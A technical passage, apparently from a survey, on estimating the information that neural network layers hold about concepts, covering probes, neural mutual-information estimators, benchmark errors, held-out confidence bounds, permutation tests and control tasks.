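Choi and colleagues tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers, using the task of identifying which of 76 words a short recording contained. The linear probe's estimates peaked in the middle of the network, while fine-tuning gave higher estimates. On the five layers where they tried a probe with 1,000 hidden units, its estimates fell between those from the linear probe and fine-tuning. This suggests that the upper layers still held much of the word information the linear probe missed, but in a nonlinear form.

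The peak also depended on the task. It was absent when the concept was one of 99 speech sounds, and it faded as the researchers removed rare words from the word task. However, the features were averages over time, and one layer's average does not determine the next layer's. The data-processing inequality therefore does not rule out a rise in the true information from one layer's average to the next.

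Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a representation is. They claim that if a linear boundary separates two equally common classes with a margin of d, the error of the linear estimate is at most e^(−d). Their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, but the result holds for a probe scored by its log loss, because each example's loss is then at most ln(1 + e^(−d)). However, d is measured in units of the classifier's score, so doubling the weights can double the margin. The margin can distinguish between layers only if something limits the size of the weights.

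The pattern persists in recent language models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations on the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. On average, the best layer was about 60% of the way through the network. Choosing the best layer and the best component within it improved average accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over the baseline.

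### Who chooses the predictors

Defenders of mutual information object that usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on an arbitrary choice of classifier family. In the table above, the faulty copy of C ranks above the layer that stores a and b with linear classifiers, but below it with small networks. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, say that restricting the analysis to linearly encoded information "seems arbitrary".

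Bayesian mutual information limits the data instead of the predictor. It is the reduction in log loss that a learner gets from Z after seeing N labelled examples. Under certain conditions, as N grows, it converges to I(Z;C) if the learner's model can represent the true distribution, and otherwise to the usable information for that model. With limited data, it can be negative.

In their experiments, they plot the measure against N. On English parts of speech, random word vectors were far less informative than fastText at first but nearly caught up with more data, as the theory predicts for two codes that both identify the word. On dependency labels with very few examples, BERT and similar models gave negative values because the probes overfitted their high-dimensional vectors. A curve is more informative than a single score, but it still depends on the learner, here neural networks with up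 to two layers and a particular prior over their weights.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid probes because, they argue, probe losses depend on the complexity and scale of the target and can violate the data-processing inequality. They train a network to compress blocks of activations into a limited set of codes, then count how often the codes for different blocks occur together. They found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that models retain information about correct continuations they do not produce.

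This removes the supervised probe but leaves the arbitrary choices. The number of codes caps the measured information, and the compressor keeps whatever helps it rebuild the activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore interpret only relative values within one experiment.

It is better to let the research question determine the family of probes. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe for what a component could extract should have exactly the same architecture as that component. They built a probe like a transformer's attention head, which combines information from different words. It recovered most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two related models. They leave open whether the models use this information. Similarly, if engineers plan to monitor a model with a linear classifier, linear classifiers are the relevant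 family.

### Probes on recent language models

A high probe score may only reflect what is obvious from the input. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures what a layer adds to a baseline B, such as the word embeddings:

I_V(Z→C|B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,Z).

Both probes receive B, so the layer gets no credit for repeating it.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) uses a simpler comparison to study which words a speaker would stress. It trains the same probe on a contextual layer of Qwen3.8 27B and on the model's embedding layer. The contextual layer held usable information about emphasis beyond the identity of the word, but this information did not appear in the model's answers when it was prompted. A trained probe may therefore be able to use information that the model cannot express.

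Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the data-processing bound into part of the scale. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input achieves, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A probe's result is its position between the two:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In a small transformer trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The highest score the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe's share of that maximum rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The probe scored lower because the new data were less informative, not because the representation was worse.

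Garg then re-examined published probes of language models. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier using only counts of short word sequences in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' accuracy does not establish that the model had inferred anything beyond the wording.

Results for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, show what usable information can add. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling on accuracy is 1. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 from a description that recorded who placed each disc but ignored later flips. When the labels instead recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 0.99, against a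 floor of 0.81. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the moves contain complete information about both. The probes' accuracy differs because of how the model encodes the board, which exact mutual information cannot detect.

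## How accurate the estimates are when the concept is a label

The proven limits on estimating mutual information apply to large values, and mutual information with a label that has few classes cannot be large. Sampling error for such labels is small and easy to reduce. Benchmarks with known answers confirm this, but they also show large errors that occur when a critic fails to learn the class from data that contain it.

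### Sampling error for a perfectly encoded label

Suppose a layer perfectly encodes a concept with k equally common classes. For the ideal critic, exp(T) is k when a shuffled pair has the right label and 0 otherwise. One shuffled pair in k has the right label, so the average of exp(T) is 1, the average of its square is k, and its variance is k − 1. Song and Ermon showed that this variance is at least exp(I) − 1 for any distribution. Here I is ln k, so the variance equals that minimum.

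With n independent shuffled pairs, the standard error of the partition term is √((k − 1)/n). If this error is small, the estimate in nats has almost the same error. The joint pairs add no error because each has a score of ln k.

| Concept | Ceiling (nats) | Variance | Standard error, 128 pairs | Standard error, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.69 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ten digits | 2.30 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
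| 4,000 image classes | 8.29 | 3,999 | 5.6 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 words | 10.8 | 49,999 | 20 | 2.2 |

For ten classes, the error is about 12% of the true value with a single batch of 128 pairs and about 1% with 10,000 pairs. The upward bias, roughly (k − 1)/(2n) for k classes and n pairs, falls from 0.04 nats to less than 0.001. A probe avoids this error because it has no partition term to estimate.

The variance equals the average density ratio over joint pairs, minus 1. For a label c, that ratio is p(c|z)/p(c), which is at most 1/p(c). The average of 1/p(c) over the labels is k, the number of classes, so the variance is at most k − 1 for any layer, even when the classes are unequal.

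For a rare concept, even a small error can be large relative to the true value. If 1% of inputs have a property and the layer encodes it perfectly, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats. The variance of exp(T) over shuffled pairs is still 1, so 10,000 of them leave a standard error of 0.01 nats, or 18% of the true value. Most of that error comes from pairs that match a vector with the property to a positive label, which occur on average once in 10,000 shuffled pairs and have an exp(T) of 100. The joint pairs now add error too, because T is 4.6 for 1% of them and 0.01 for the rest.

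Foresti and colleagues also point out that, for distributions in general, the log density ratio can vary so much between joint pairs that its average is noisy even for an estimator that uses the exact ratio. They built a test in which one outcome dominates and the others carry much of the information. At a true value of 3 nats, MINE's error was 1.00 nats on this test, compared with 0.05 on correlated Gaussian variables. They attribute such errors to estimators failing to learn the highly variable parts of the distribution.

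The estimates are less reliable when the concept has many values. If the concept is one of 50,000 equally common words, 82% of samples of 10,000 shuffled pairs contain no correct match, so the estimate can rise far above the true value. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 5 million pairs. Real words are not equally common, which lowers the entropy but, for a perfect encoding, not the variance. When the concept is a whole sentence, McAllester and Stratos's theorem also applies. A twenty-word sentence with 3 nats of uncertainty per word has an entropy of 60 nats, but without assumptions about the distribution, at most 32.6 nats can be certified from a million pairs.

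### Benchmarks before 2026

These calculations assume an ideal critic. Testing a trained one requires data with known mutual information, and for years researchers mostly used Gaussian variables. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more varied set of 40 tasks. They start from Gaussian and long-tailed Student distributions and apply reversible transformations, which leave the mutual information unchanged. Each variable had between 1 and 25 dimensions, the true mutual information went up to 2 nats, and nine estimators received 10,000 samples per task.

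Neural estimators had a clear advantage when only a few coordinates were correlated. In tasks with only two correlated pairs, Kraskov's nearest-neighbour estimator recovered about 70% of the mutual information when each variable had five dimensions and 10% when each had 25, while the neural estimators remained stable. This is encouraging for concepts that a layer encodes in a few directions. When Czyż and colleagues spread 1 nat of mutual information over ten pairs of coordinates, the neural estimators also missed some of it.

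Another test rotated each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian variable by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the centre. The rotation is reversible and doesn't change the variable's overall distribution, but it twists the relationship between the two variables into a spiral. The estimates became less accurate as the spiral tightened. In a separate comparison, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on ordinary Gaussian variables, but already inaccurate at 2 nats after a spiral transformation. Two nats is less than the maximum for a ten-class label, so a low true value does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

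Student distributions were hard for every estimator. Shortening the tails helped, but the results remained much worse than for Gaussian variables with similar dimensions and mutual information. None of the tasks involved a label. Gaussian tests are still common. For example, *NMINE* (Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki, 2026) tested a MINE-based estimator on Gaussian variables with one to eight dimensions.

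Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, paired different examples of the same class, using images and text. If two paired examples share nothing except the class, and each reveals its class without error, their mutual information is exactly the entropy of the class. Two images that both show a 0 or both show a 1 therefore share 1 bit. Combining several digits in one image raises the total, and giving the second image the wrong class with probability β multiplies it by 1 − H(β), with H in bits. For β = 0.1, one bit becomes 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, the same as for the noisy bit.

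With 1 bit of shared information, MINE's average estimate was between 0.996 and 0.997 bits whether the images had 100 pixels or 10,000. SMILE with τ = 1 gave about 0.753 bits, and its clipping explains the shortfall. The ideal exp(T) is either 2 or 0, and clipping raises the 0 to 0.37. This raises the partition term to 1.18, which lowers the estimate to 0.756 bits.

At higher mutual information, the best method depended on the data. At 10 bits, SMILE without clipping had the lowest mean squared error on Gaussian variables, NWJ on images, and SMILE with τ = 1 on text. InfoNCE had a mean squared error between 16.7 and 18.4 on all three, mostly because its batches of 64 capped its estimates at 6 bits. Plain Donsker-Varadhan training had an error of about 10 million on the Gaussian variables but 9.5 on images and 2.3 on text, so its instability on Gaussian tests does not predict its behaviour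 on other data. Deepening the critic from one layer to five made no consistent difference.

These errors reflect how the estimators behave during training more than how accurate they would be in a careful measurement. Lee and Rhee changed the true value every 4,000 steps and averaged over all of those steps, including the first ones, before the critic had adjusted. They also drew all pairs from the same 50,000 examples used for training.

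### Ten image classes, in embeddings and in pixels

Foresti and colleagues extended the same-class method and compared seven estimators from three families. Their test on compressed photographs, mentioned earlier, used CIFAR-10 images compressed by a ResNet, a standard network design. They ran the same test on the 784 raw pixels of MNIST digits, with 50,000 pairs of images. The table gives the range of errors in nats for true values above zero. WKL is a neighbour-based method. MINDE is a diffusion estimator with two versions, one that models one variable given the other and one that models both together.

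| Estimator | CIFAR-10, 16 dimensions | CIFAR-10, 512 dimensions | MNIST pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.24–0.40 |
| NWJ | 0.02–0.03 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.41–1.36 |
| InfoNCE | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | too slow |
| Kraskov's estimator | 0.00–0.01 | too slow | too slow |
| WKL | 0.50–2.30 | too slow | too slow |
| MINDE, conditional | 0.12–0.23 | unstable | 0.18–0.51 |
| MINDE, joint | 4.10–6.50 | unstable | unstable |

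On the CIFAR-10 vectors, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were as accurate as expected from the calculations for a ten-class label. When the two vectors were independent, all three had an error of 0.00. The joint version of MINDE was off by 4.06 nats on independent 16-dimensional vectors, another sign that its errors accumulate.

On raw MNIST pixels, MINE's error was much larger, even though the label still had only ten values. Sampling error in the partition term cannot explain this, because that error depends on the density ratio and not on the number of pixels. MINE's relative error was also largest when the true mutual information was low. The estimate was off by 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5 nats, and by 0.40 nats when it was 2.3 nats.

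The variational estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels but were nearly perfect on the compressed vectors. In theory, a critic can learn to compress the images during training. Foresti and colleagues conclude that in practice it often doesn't, and that compressing the data first improves even neural estimators.

Estimates from raw pixels can be accurate, however. Lee and Rhee measured one bit almost exactly from images of 0s and 1s, and Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated 3.13 bits on noisy MNIST, where the true value is at most 3.32. The tests differ in their critics, training and image preparation, so the error on pixels depends on the whole procedure, not just the choice of bound.

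Foresti and colleagues also replaced the digit class with a continuous property, the brightness of the image. MINE's error was 0.08 nats when the true mutual information was 1 nat, and 2.30 nats when it was 5. The conditional version of MINDE was less accurate than MINE at 2 and 3 nats, but its error at 5 nats was 0.93.

### No estimator wins everywhere

The same benchmark includes a test that pairs a continuous variable with a label, which is closer to the problem of a layer and a concept. The continuous variable is Gaussian, and the label records which of several nearly equally likely intervals it falls in. The variable therefore determines the label, and the mutual information is the label's entropy. These are the errors in nats with 10,000 samples:

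| True value (nats) | Approximate number of label values | MINE | InfoNCE | Kraskov's estimator | MINDE, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 400 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 0.88 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.07 | 3.93 | 6.12 | 4.96 |

The estimates are accurate for a few classes and poor for thousands, as the variance calculation predicts. Kraskov's estimator was the most accurate up to 8 nats, but its error jumped to 6.12 at 10 nats, where there were more label values than samples. WKL's error equalled the true value in every row, as it would if the estimator always returned zero. The same happened on the CIFAR-10 vectors.

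WKL was nevertheless the most accurate method on another task. Foresti and colleagues trained reversible networks to transform Gaussian variables into shapes such as two interleaved half-circles. For the half-circles, when the true mutual information was 2 nats, WKL was off by 0.01 nats, MINE by 0.38 and Kraskov's estimator by 0.43.

The diffusion estimators did best when there was a lot of information spread over many dimensions. With 64-dimensional Gaussian variables and a true value of 128 nats, the conditional version of MINDE gave 99.6, while MINE gave 9.5 and InfoNCE gave 6.24, the natural logarithm of 512. But MINDE needed far more data. On four-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true value of 8 nats, it gave 360 nats from 100 samples and 7.8 from 100,000, while MINE gave 6.2 and 6.7 from the same sample sizes.

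For a label with a few classes, these results favour Kraskov's estimator in low dimensions and a critic in high dimensions. They give no reason to use a diffusion model, because its advantage appears at mutual information values too high for such a label to reach.

Foresti and colleagues identify one more obstacle at high values, which affects even the correlated Gaussian case. There the mutual information depends only on the correlation ρ, through I = −½ log(1 − ρ²), and correlations are easy to estimate. But a small error Δρ changes I by about

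ΔI = Δρ · ρ / (1 − ρ²),

and the factor multiplying Δρ grows roughly as exp(2I). They take 10⁻⁶ as the approximate precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. When ρ falls short of 1 by that amount, I is 6.56 nats, and an error of the same size in ρ changes I by about half a nat. They note that many of their estimates levelled off near this value. The actual precision is nearer 10⁻⁷, which would raise the figure to about 7.7 nats, but the problem is the same. Different estimators can therefore level off at similar values without sharing a flaw in their formulas.

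For a label with few classes, this effect is negligible. At 2.3 nats, an error of 10⁻⁶ in ρ changes the result by 0.0001 nats. For a yes-or-no concept whose two answers are equally likely, the mutual information depends on how often the layer's copy is wrong. Raising that error rate from 10% to 10.1% changes the mutual information by 0.002 nats, and raising it from zero to one in a million changes it by even less.

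### From benchmarks to real activations

The low errors on CIFAR-10 vectors reflect how clearly the vectors encode the class as much as how good the estimators are. Two vectors can share 2.3 nats about the class only if each reveals the class almost perfectly. If each vector revealed only a guess that was right 95% of the time, with wrong guesses spread evenly over the other classes, the two would share only 1.77 nats. Several estimators came within 0.03 nats of the full value, so the ResNet must have separated the ten classes almost completely, which makes the critic's task about as easy as it could be.

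The benchmark is harder than an interpretability study in one respect. Its critic must recognise the class in two vectors, while a study of I(Z;C) supplies the label directly. Such a study also loses information to imperfect encoding only once, rather than once for each vector. In the 95% example, each vector would contain 1.99 nats about the class, more than it shares with the other vector.

The more important difference is the choice of concept. An interpretability study may test whether a language model encodes the speaker's emphasis, or whether an object classifier encodes the lighting in a photograph. Training may not have made such a concept easy to read from the activations, and the layer may encode it only weakly, among much stronger information about other things. The difficulty is learning the ideal critic from hundreds of dimensions, rather than sampling error. For example, a yes-or-no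 copy of a balanced concept that is wrong 40% of the time holds 0.020 nats of information about it. With an ideal critic, 10,000 joint and 10,000 shuffled pairs would measure this with a standard error of about 0.003.

Lee and Rhee tested the effect of unrelated information by placing digits on photographic backgrounds of varying strength. The digits remained on top, so Lee and Rhee assumed the true mutual information stayed at 2 bits. All the estimators became much less accurate once the background exceeded about 40% of its full strength. MINE performed better than most, and at full strength only its estimate was above zero.

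They also estimated the mutual information between the activations of same-class image pairs at successive layers of a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST. The estimates were low in the early layers and rose in steps where the layer's output changed size. The true values cannot rise with depth, so the early estimates must have been too low. As with linear probes, the rise shows only that later layers make the digit easier to find.

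The estimates stayed accurate when Lee and Rhee passed the images through reversible networks with random weights. So a critic does not always need a representation trained on the concept to give accurate estimates. But telling 0s from 1s is among the easiest tasks in image recognition, and random weights do not obscure the digit the way training on an unrelated task might.

When the label has only a few classes and the network was trained to separate them, a critic applied to a late layer can be accurate to a few hundredths of a nat. The benchmarks include no comparable error figure for concepts outside the training task, but the raw-pixel results show that the error can be several tenths of a nat even with only ten classes.

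## When a positive or a zero estimate can be believed

Benchmark designers can measure an estimator's error because they know the true mutual information, which is unknown in an interpretability study. In *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) ask whether an estimated lower bound of 0.12 means that two variables are dependent or could come from sampling noise. Researchers can usually answer this with held-out data and a simple test, but showing that a layer holds no information about a concept is much harder.

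### Memorised pairs

Suppose a layer is independent of a balanced yes-or-no concept. A flexible critic can still memorise the label of every training vector. If it scores the memorised label 3 and the other label −3, the Donsker-Varadhan value on the training pairs is 0.69 nats, the full entropy of the label. On new examples, the critic's predictions are right half the time, and the value is −2.31 nats.

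Even a linear classifier can memorise its training labels. On a layer of 512 units, it can fit any labelling of up to 513 examples, provided the vectors are in general position. A linear probe trained and scored on the same 500 sentences can therefore appear to find any concept, even when the labels were assigned by coin flips.

With continuous variables the false estimate can be larger, because no label entropy limits it. Lin, Sur and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, trained MINE-f on 300 pairs of independent 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The estimate exceeded 3 nats, and it was still positive in a version that stopped training early. Perfect memorisation of 300 pairs would give ln 300 = 5.7 nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues found no visible change in the training curve as the estimate passed the true value, so waiting for a plateau doesn't help.

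### A fixed critic and fresh data

The remedy is to train T on one set of examples, freeze it, and compute the bound on another. The bound is at most the true mutual information for every T, even a badly trained one. Because T was not trained on the held-out examples, the expected value of the NWJ estimate on them equals the NWJ bound for that T, and so does not exceed the true mutual information. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate keeps a small upward bias even on held-out data, because it takes the logarithm of an estimated partition term.

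Lin and colleagues built their estimator, DEMINE, on this idea. They use half of the data to train T and the other half to compute

E_joint[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T)] + 1,

which is the NWJ bound with the constant 1 moved out of T. They also keep T between fixed limits. Hoeffding's inequality then says how far each average is likely to stray from its true value, and this gives a confidence interval for the bound.

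For scores between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues calculate that 10,742 held-out pairs put the estimate within 0.1 nats of the bound's true value with 95% confidence. They contrast this with 18.8 million pairs for MINE with a 10,000-weight critic. The comparison is misleading because the larger figure comes from the sample-size theorem in which McAllester and Stratos found errors, and because it concerns the best value the network can reach, whereas DEMINE's interval covers only the value for the T found in training.

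The proof for DEMINE also has a gap, since it treats the held-out vectors as independent of the held-out labels although each vector is paired with a label. Using each input in only one shuffled pair fixes this. The shuffled pairs are then independent of one another, and about 6,200 held-out inputs are enough for the same interval.

For the noisy bit, the best T with scores between −1 and 1 gives a bound of 0.345 nats, a little below the true mutual information of 0.368. If the estimate is 0.345 with a margin of 0.1, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the layer holds at least 0.245 nats of information about the concept. The upper end of the interval, 0.445, applies only to the bound for this T, so the mutual information could be higher.

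A probe does better here because it has no partition term. If a probe for the noisy bit outputs only probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and the label frequencies are known, about 900 held-out examples give a margin of 0.1 nats around the full 0.368 nats.

These guarantees fail if the held-out examples influence T. A researcher who trains fifty critics and reports the highest held-out score has fitted the held-out set too, so the critic should be chosen on a separate validation set. The guarantees also fail if the training and held-out sets are not independent, so neighbouring words from one document, or recordings of one speaker, should go into the same set. Lin and colleagues followed this rule when they applied DEMINE to brain scans of 40 people listening to stories, training on 20 people and testing on the other 20.

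### The permutation test

A permutation test can show that dependence is present without bounded scores or an accurate value in nats. It goes as follows:

1. Train T on the training pairs and freeze it.
2. Compute the estimate on the held-out pairs.
3. Shuffle the labels among the held-out inputs and compute the estimate again with the same T.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 199 shuffled estimates.
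5. Count the shuffled estimates that equal or exceed the real one, add 1, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

If none of the 199 shuffled estimates reaches the real one, p = 1/200 = 0.005. The added 1 counts the real ordering. If Z and C are independent, the real ordering is one of 200 equally likely orderings, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of giving the strictly highest estimate. This holds for any distribution of the activations and any quality of T. A poor T makes the test less likely to detect dependence but doesn't raise the rate of false alarms. Lee and colleagues' check on their robot codes, in which the estimates dropped after shuffling, is an informal version of this test without a p-value.

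Xu, Liu and Sutherland point out that the test needs only one part of the bound, the mean score of the matched pairs. If the noisy partition term averages over every pairing of held-out vectors and labels, shuffling the labels rearranges the pairings without changing their average, so the term drops out of the test. This is true of InfoNCE, NWJ and MINE.

That makes the test sensitive to weak encodings. For example, the earlier copy that was wrong 40% of the time holds only 0.020 nats about a balanced concept. On 1,000 held-out examples, the copy agrees with the real labels about 60% of the time. With shuffled labels it agrees about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the real result is about six standard deviations above the shuffled average.

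Mutual information may not be the best basis for a test that only needs to detect dependence. Xu, Liu and Sutherland compared tests based on neural bounds with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures the total covariance between features of one variable and features of the other. With suitable features, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. They trained networks to choose the features that would make the HSIC test most likely to detect a real dependence. HSIC with these learned features generally needed the fewest test examples across two artificial datasets, simulated brain cells of a moving rat, and measurements of wine.

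They also tried training a critic directly for power, by maximising the gap between its mean scores on joint and shuffled pairs relative to the spread of the scores. To their surprise, critics trained on InfoNCE or NWJ did better. For InfoNCE, this may be because the critic can add any function of z to its scores. This increases the spread but doesn't affect a permutation test, because it adds the same total to every shuffle.

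Setting examples aside for training leaves fewer for the test. On small datasets, HSIC tests with standard features beat some of the trained tests, because they needed no training and could use all the data for the test. With more data, the trained tests were ahead. Xu, Liu and Sutherland believed theirs were the first independence tests built on neural bounds, but Lin and colleagues had used DEMINE to test for dependence in 2019.

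### Testing thousands of neurons

Permutation tests also work for single neurons, where no critic is needed. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, applied them to TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency-department patients and used as concepts 660 diagnostic codes, ranging from broad groups such as circulatory disease to specific conditions. For each neuron and concept they computed saliency, a normalised mutual information, and selectivity, the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency.

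The network has 24 layers with 192 neurons each, so there are about three million combinations of neuron and concept. At the usual 5% threshold, about 150,000 of them would look significant even if no neuron carried any information about any concept. Knauer and colleagues therefore shuffle the concept labels repeatedly, record the largest estimate from each shuffle, and require a real estimate to stand out from these maxima. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate that passes, even among three million combinations. They shuffle all the concept labels together, which keeps each patient's diagnoses together and breaks only their link to the activations.

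Fewer than 1% of neurons passed. TabPFN may still encode many of the concepts, because a layer can spread a concept over many neurons, as in the earlier example where C depends on whether two coordinates match.

### Why a low estimate does not show absence

A held-out bound clearly above zero shows that the trained T can extract information about the concept from Z. A bound near zero could mean either that the layer holds no information about the concept or that T failed to extract it, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

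Lin and colleagues' own tests include such a failure. With 300 pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors, DEMINE first detected significant dependence at a correlation of 0.3 per coordinate, where the true mutual information is 0.94 nats. It did not detect the dependence at a correlation of 0.2, although the true value there is 0.41 nats, more than the noisy bit holds. More data would help in that case.

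Xu, Liu and Sutherland give a more extreme example, in which they draw two independent Gaussian numbers and replace the fifteenth decimal place of one with that of the other. The shared digit gives the two numbers about 2.30 nats of mutual information, as much as a layer has with a ten-class label it encodes perfectly. A test based on ordinary distances between points would need an impractically large number of samples to detect the dependence. A critic that used only the fifteenth decimal place would detect it at once, but nothing in the data gives a reason to choose that place.

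The same problem affects claims that a method has erased a concept. In the earlier example, where C records whether two random signs a and b match, a linear probe recovers C perfectly from a layer that stores a and ab. An erasure method that replaced ab with b would reduce every linear probe to chance, but the layer would still contain all 0.693 nats of information about C, and a nonlinear probe could recover it. A linear probe that performs at chance therefore shows only that the concept is not linearly available.

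A planted signal can make a low estimate more informative. The researcher takes a concept that the layer is known to encode, randomly flips its labels until only 0.02 nats of mutual information remain, and runs the same procedure. If the procedure detects the planted signal but not the concept of interest, the low estimate is probably not due to a small sample. The layer could still encode the concept in a form that is harder to learn than the planted signal.

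### What an upper bound requires

Absence calls for an upper bound, a value that the mutual information cannot exceed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed one for training models to reduce mutual information. In the present notation it is

I_CLUB = E_joint[log p(c|z)] − E_shuffled[log p(c|z)].

The formula compares how probable a label is given its own vector with how probable it is given an unrelated one. It equals the mutual information plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, from shuffled to joint pairs. Since a divergence is never negative, the formula gives a true upper bound on the mutual information.

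CLUB's upper bound can be loose. For the noisy bit, the joint average is −0.325 and the shuffled average is −1.204, so CLUB gives 0.879 nats. The true value is 0.368, and even the label's entropy, an upper bound that requires no estimation, is lower at 0.693. For a perfectly encoded label, CLUB is infinite. It becomes useful near independence, as with the copy that is wrong 40% of the time, where it gives 0.041 nats, about twice the true value.

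A more serious difficulty is that the formula needs the true p(c|z). In practice, a trained classifier q(c|z) replaces it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If q ignores z, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero, whatever the true mutual information is. For the layer that stores a and b, the best linear classifier gives both labels a probability of one half, so with this classifier CLUB's estimate is zero, although the mutual information is 0.693 nats. A failed classifier therefore gives the same result that someone trying to prove erasure hopes to find.

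Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate remains an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the shuffled one. Otherwise, the estimate's error is less than ε if the divergence between q and the true p(c|z) is within ε. But that divergence is also the amount by which the probe q underestimates the mutual information, so anyone who could show that it is small would already have an upper bound on I(Z;C).

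A zero estimate can be checked independently when part of the distribution is known by design. If a network adds Gaussian noise to a layer, both in training and in use, the distribution of Z for a given input is known exactly. For any reference distribution r, the average divergence of p(z|x) from r(z) is an upper bound on I(X;Z), as Cheng and colleagues describe, and I(Z;C) cannot exceed I(X;Z). Suppose a unit's value stays within 0.1 of zero before the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard Gaussian as r, the divergence is at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so the unit holds at most 0.005 nats of information about any concept. This bound doesn't depend on the choice of critic, but most trained networks don't add such noise.

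### Control tasks

A probe may do well on held-out data without relying on the concept. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "dog" is a noun in both the training and test sentences, so a probe could learn a separate label for each word and still do well on sentences it has never seen.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far probes can get in this way. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever the word occurred. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity, in their sense, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. These are the results on the first layer of ELMo:

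| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its slight advantage on the real task may reflect memorisation. Dropout, which restrains a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

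The control also changes how two of ELMo's layers compare. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher on parts of speech because it makes the word's identity easier to read.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task differs from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when its experiments replaced the trained language model with a random one, so it must depend on the representation too. This is because a control label is a function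 of the word, so any layer that identifies the word contains the information needed to predict the label. A high control score shows that the layer makes words easy to recognise and that the probe can store a label for each.

A stricter train-test split can keep a probe from relying on memorised labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of times a character occurs in a word, and no test word appears in the training set. Memorised labels don't help with new words, so no control task is needed. The study concludes that its probes reflect genuine content in the representations. However, a probe could still gain some accuracy from word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

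### Correlated concepts and conditional information

Z may encode a property B, such as word length or letter counts, that is correlated with the concept C. If B agrees with C on nine inputs in ten, as in the earlier case, a permutation test on a layer that copies B would correctly detect dependence on C, even though the layer doesn't encode C separately.

Conditional mutual information measures what Z adds about C for someone who already knows B:

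I(Z;C|B) = I(Z;C,B) − I(Z;B).

If Z is a copy of B, both terms are 0.693 nats and the difference is zero. If Z is a copy of C, the terms are 0.693 and 0.368 nats, and the difference is 0.325 nats.

Ordinary shuffling doesn't work here because it breaks C's link to B as well as its link to Z. If B has only a few values, the researcher can shuffle C among inputs with the same B. If B is continuous or has many dimensions, few inputs share a value. As alternatives, Mukherjee and colleagues tried swapping labels between inputs with similar values of B, training a generative model to produce plausible labels for each B, and estimating the two terms of the formula separately and subtracting.

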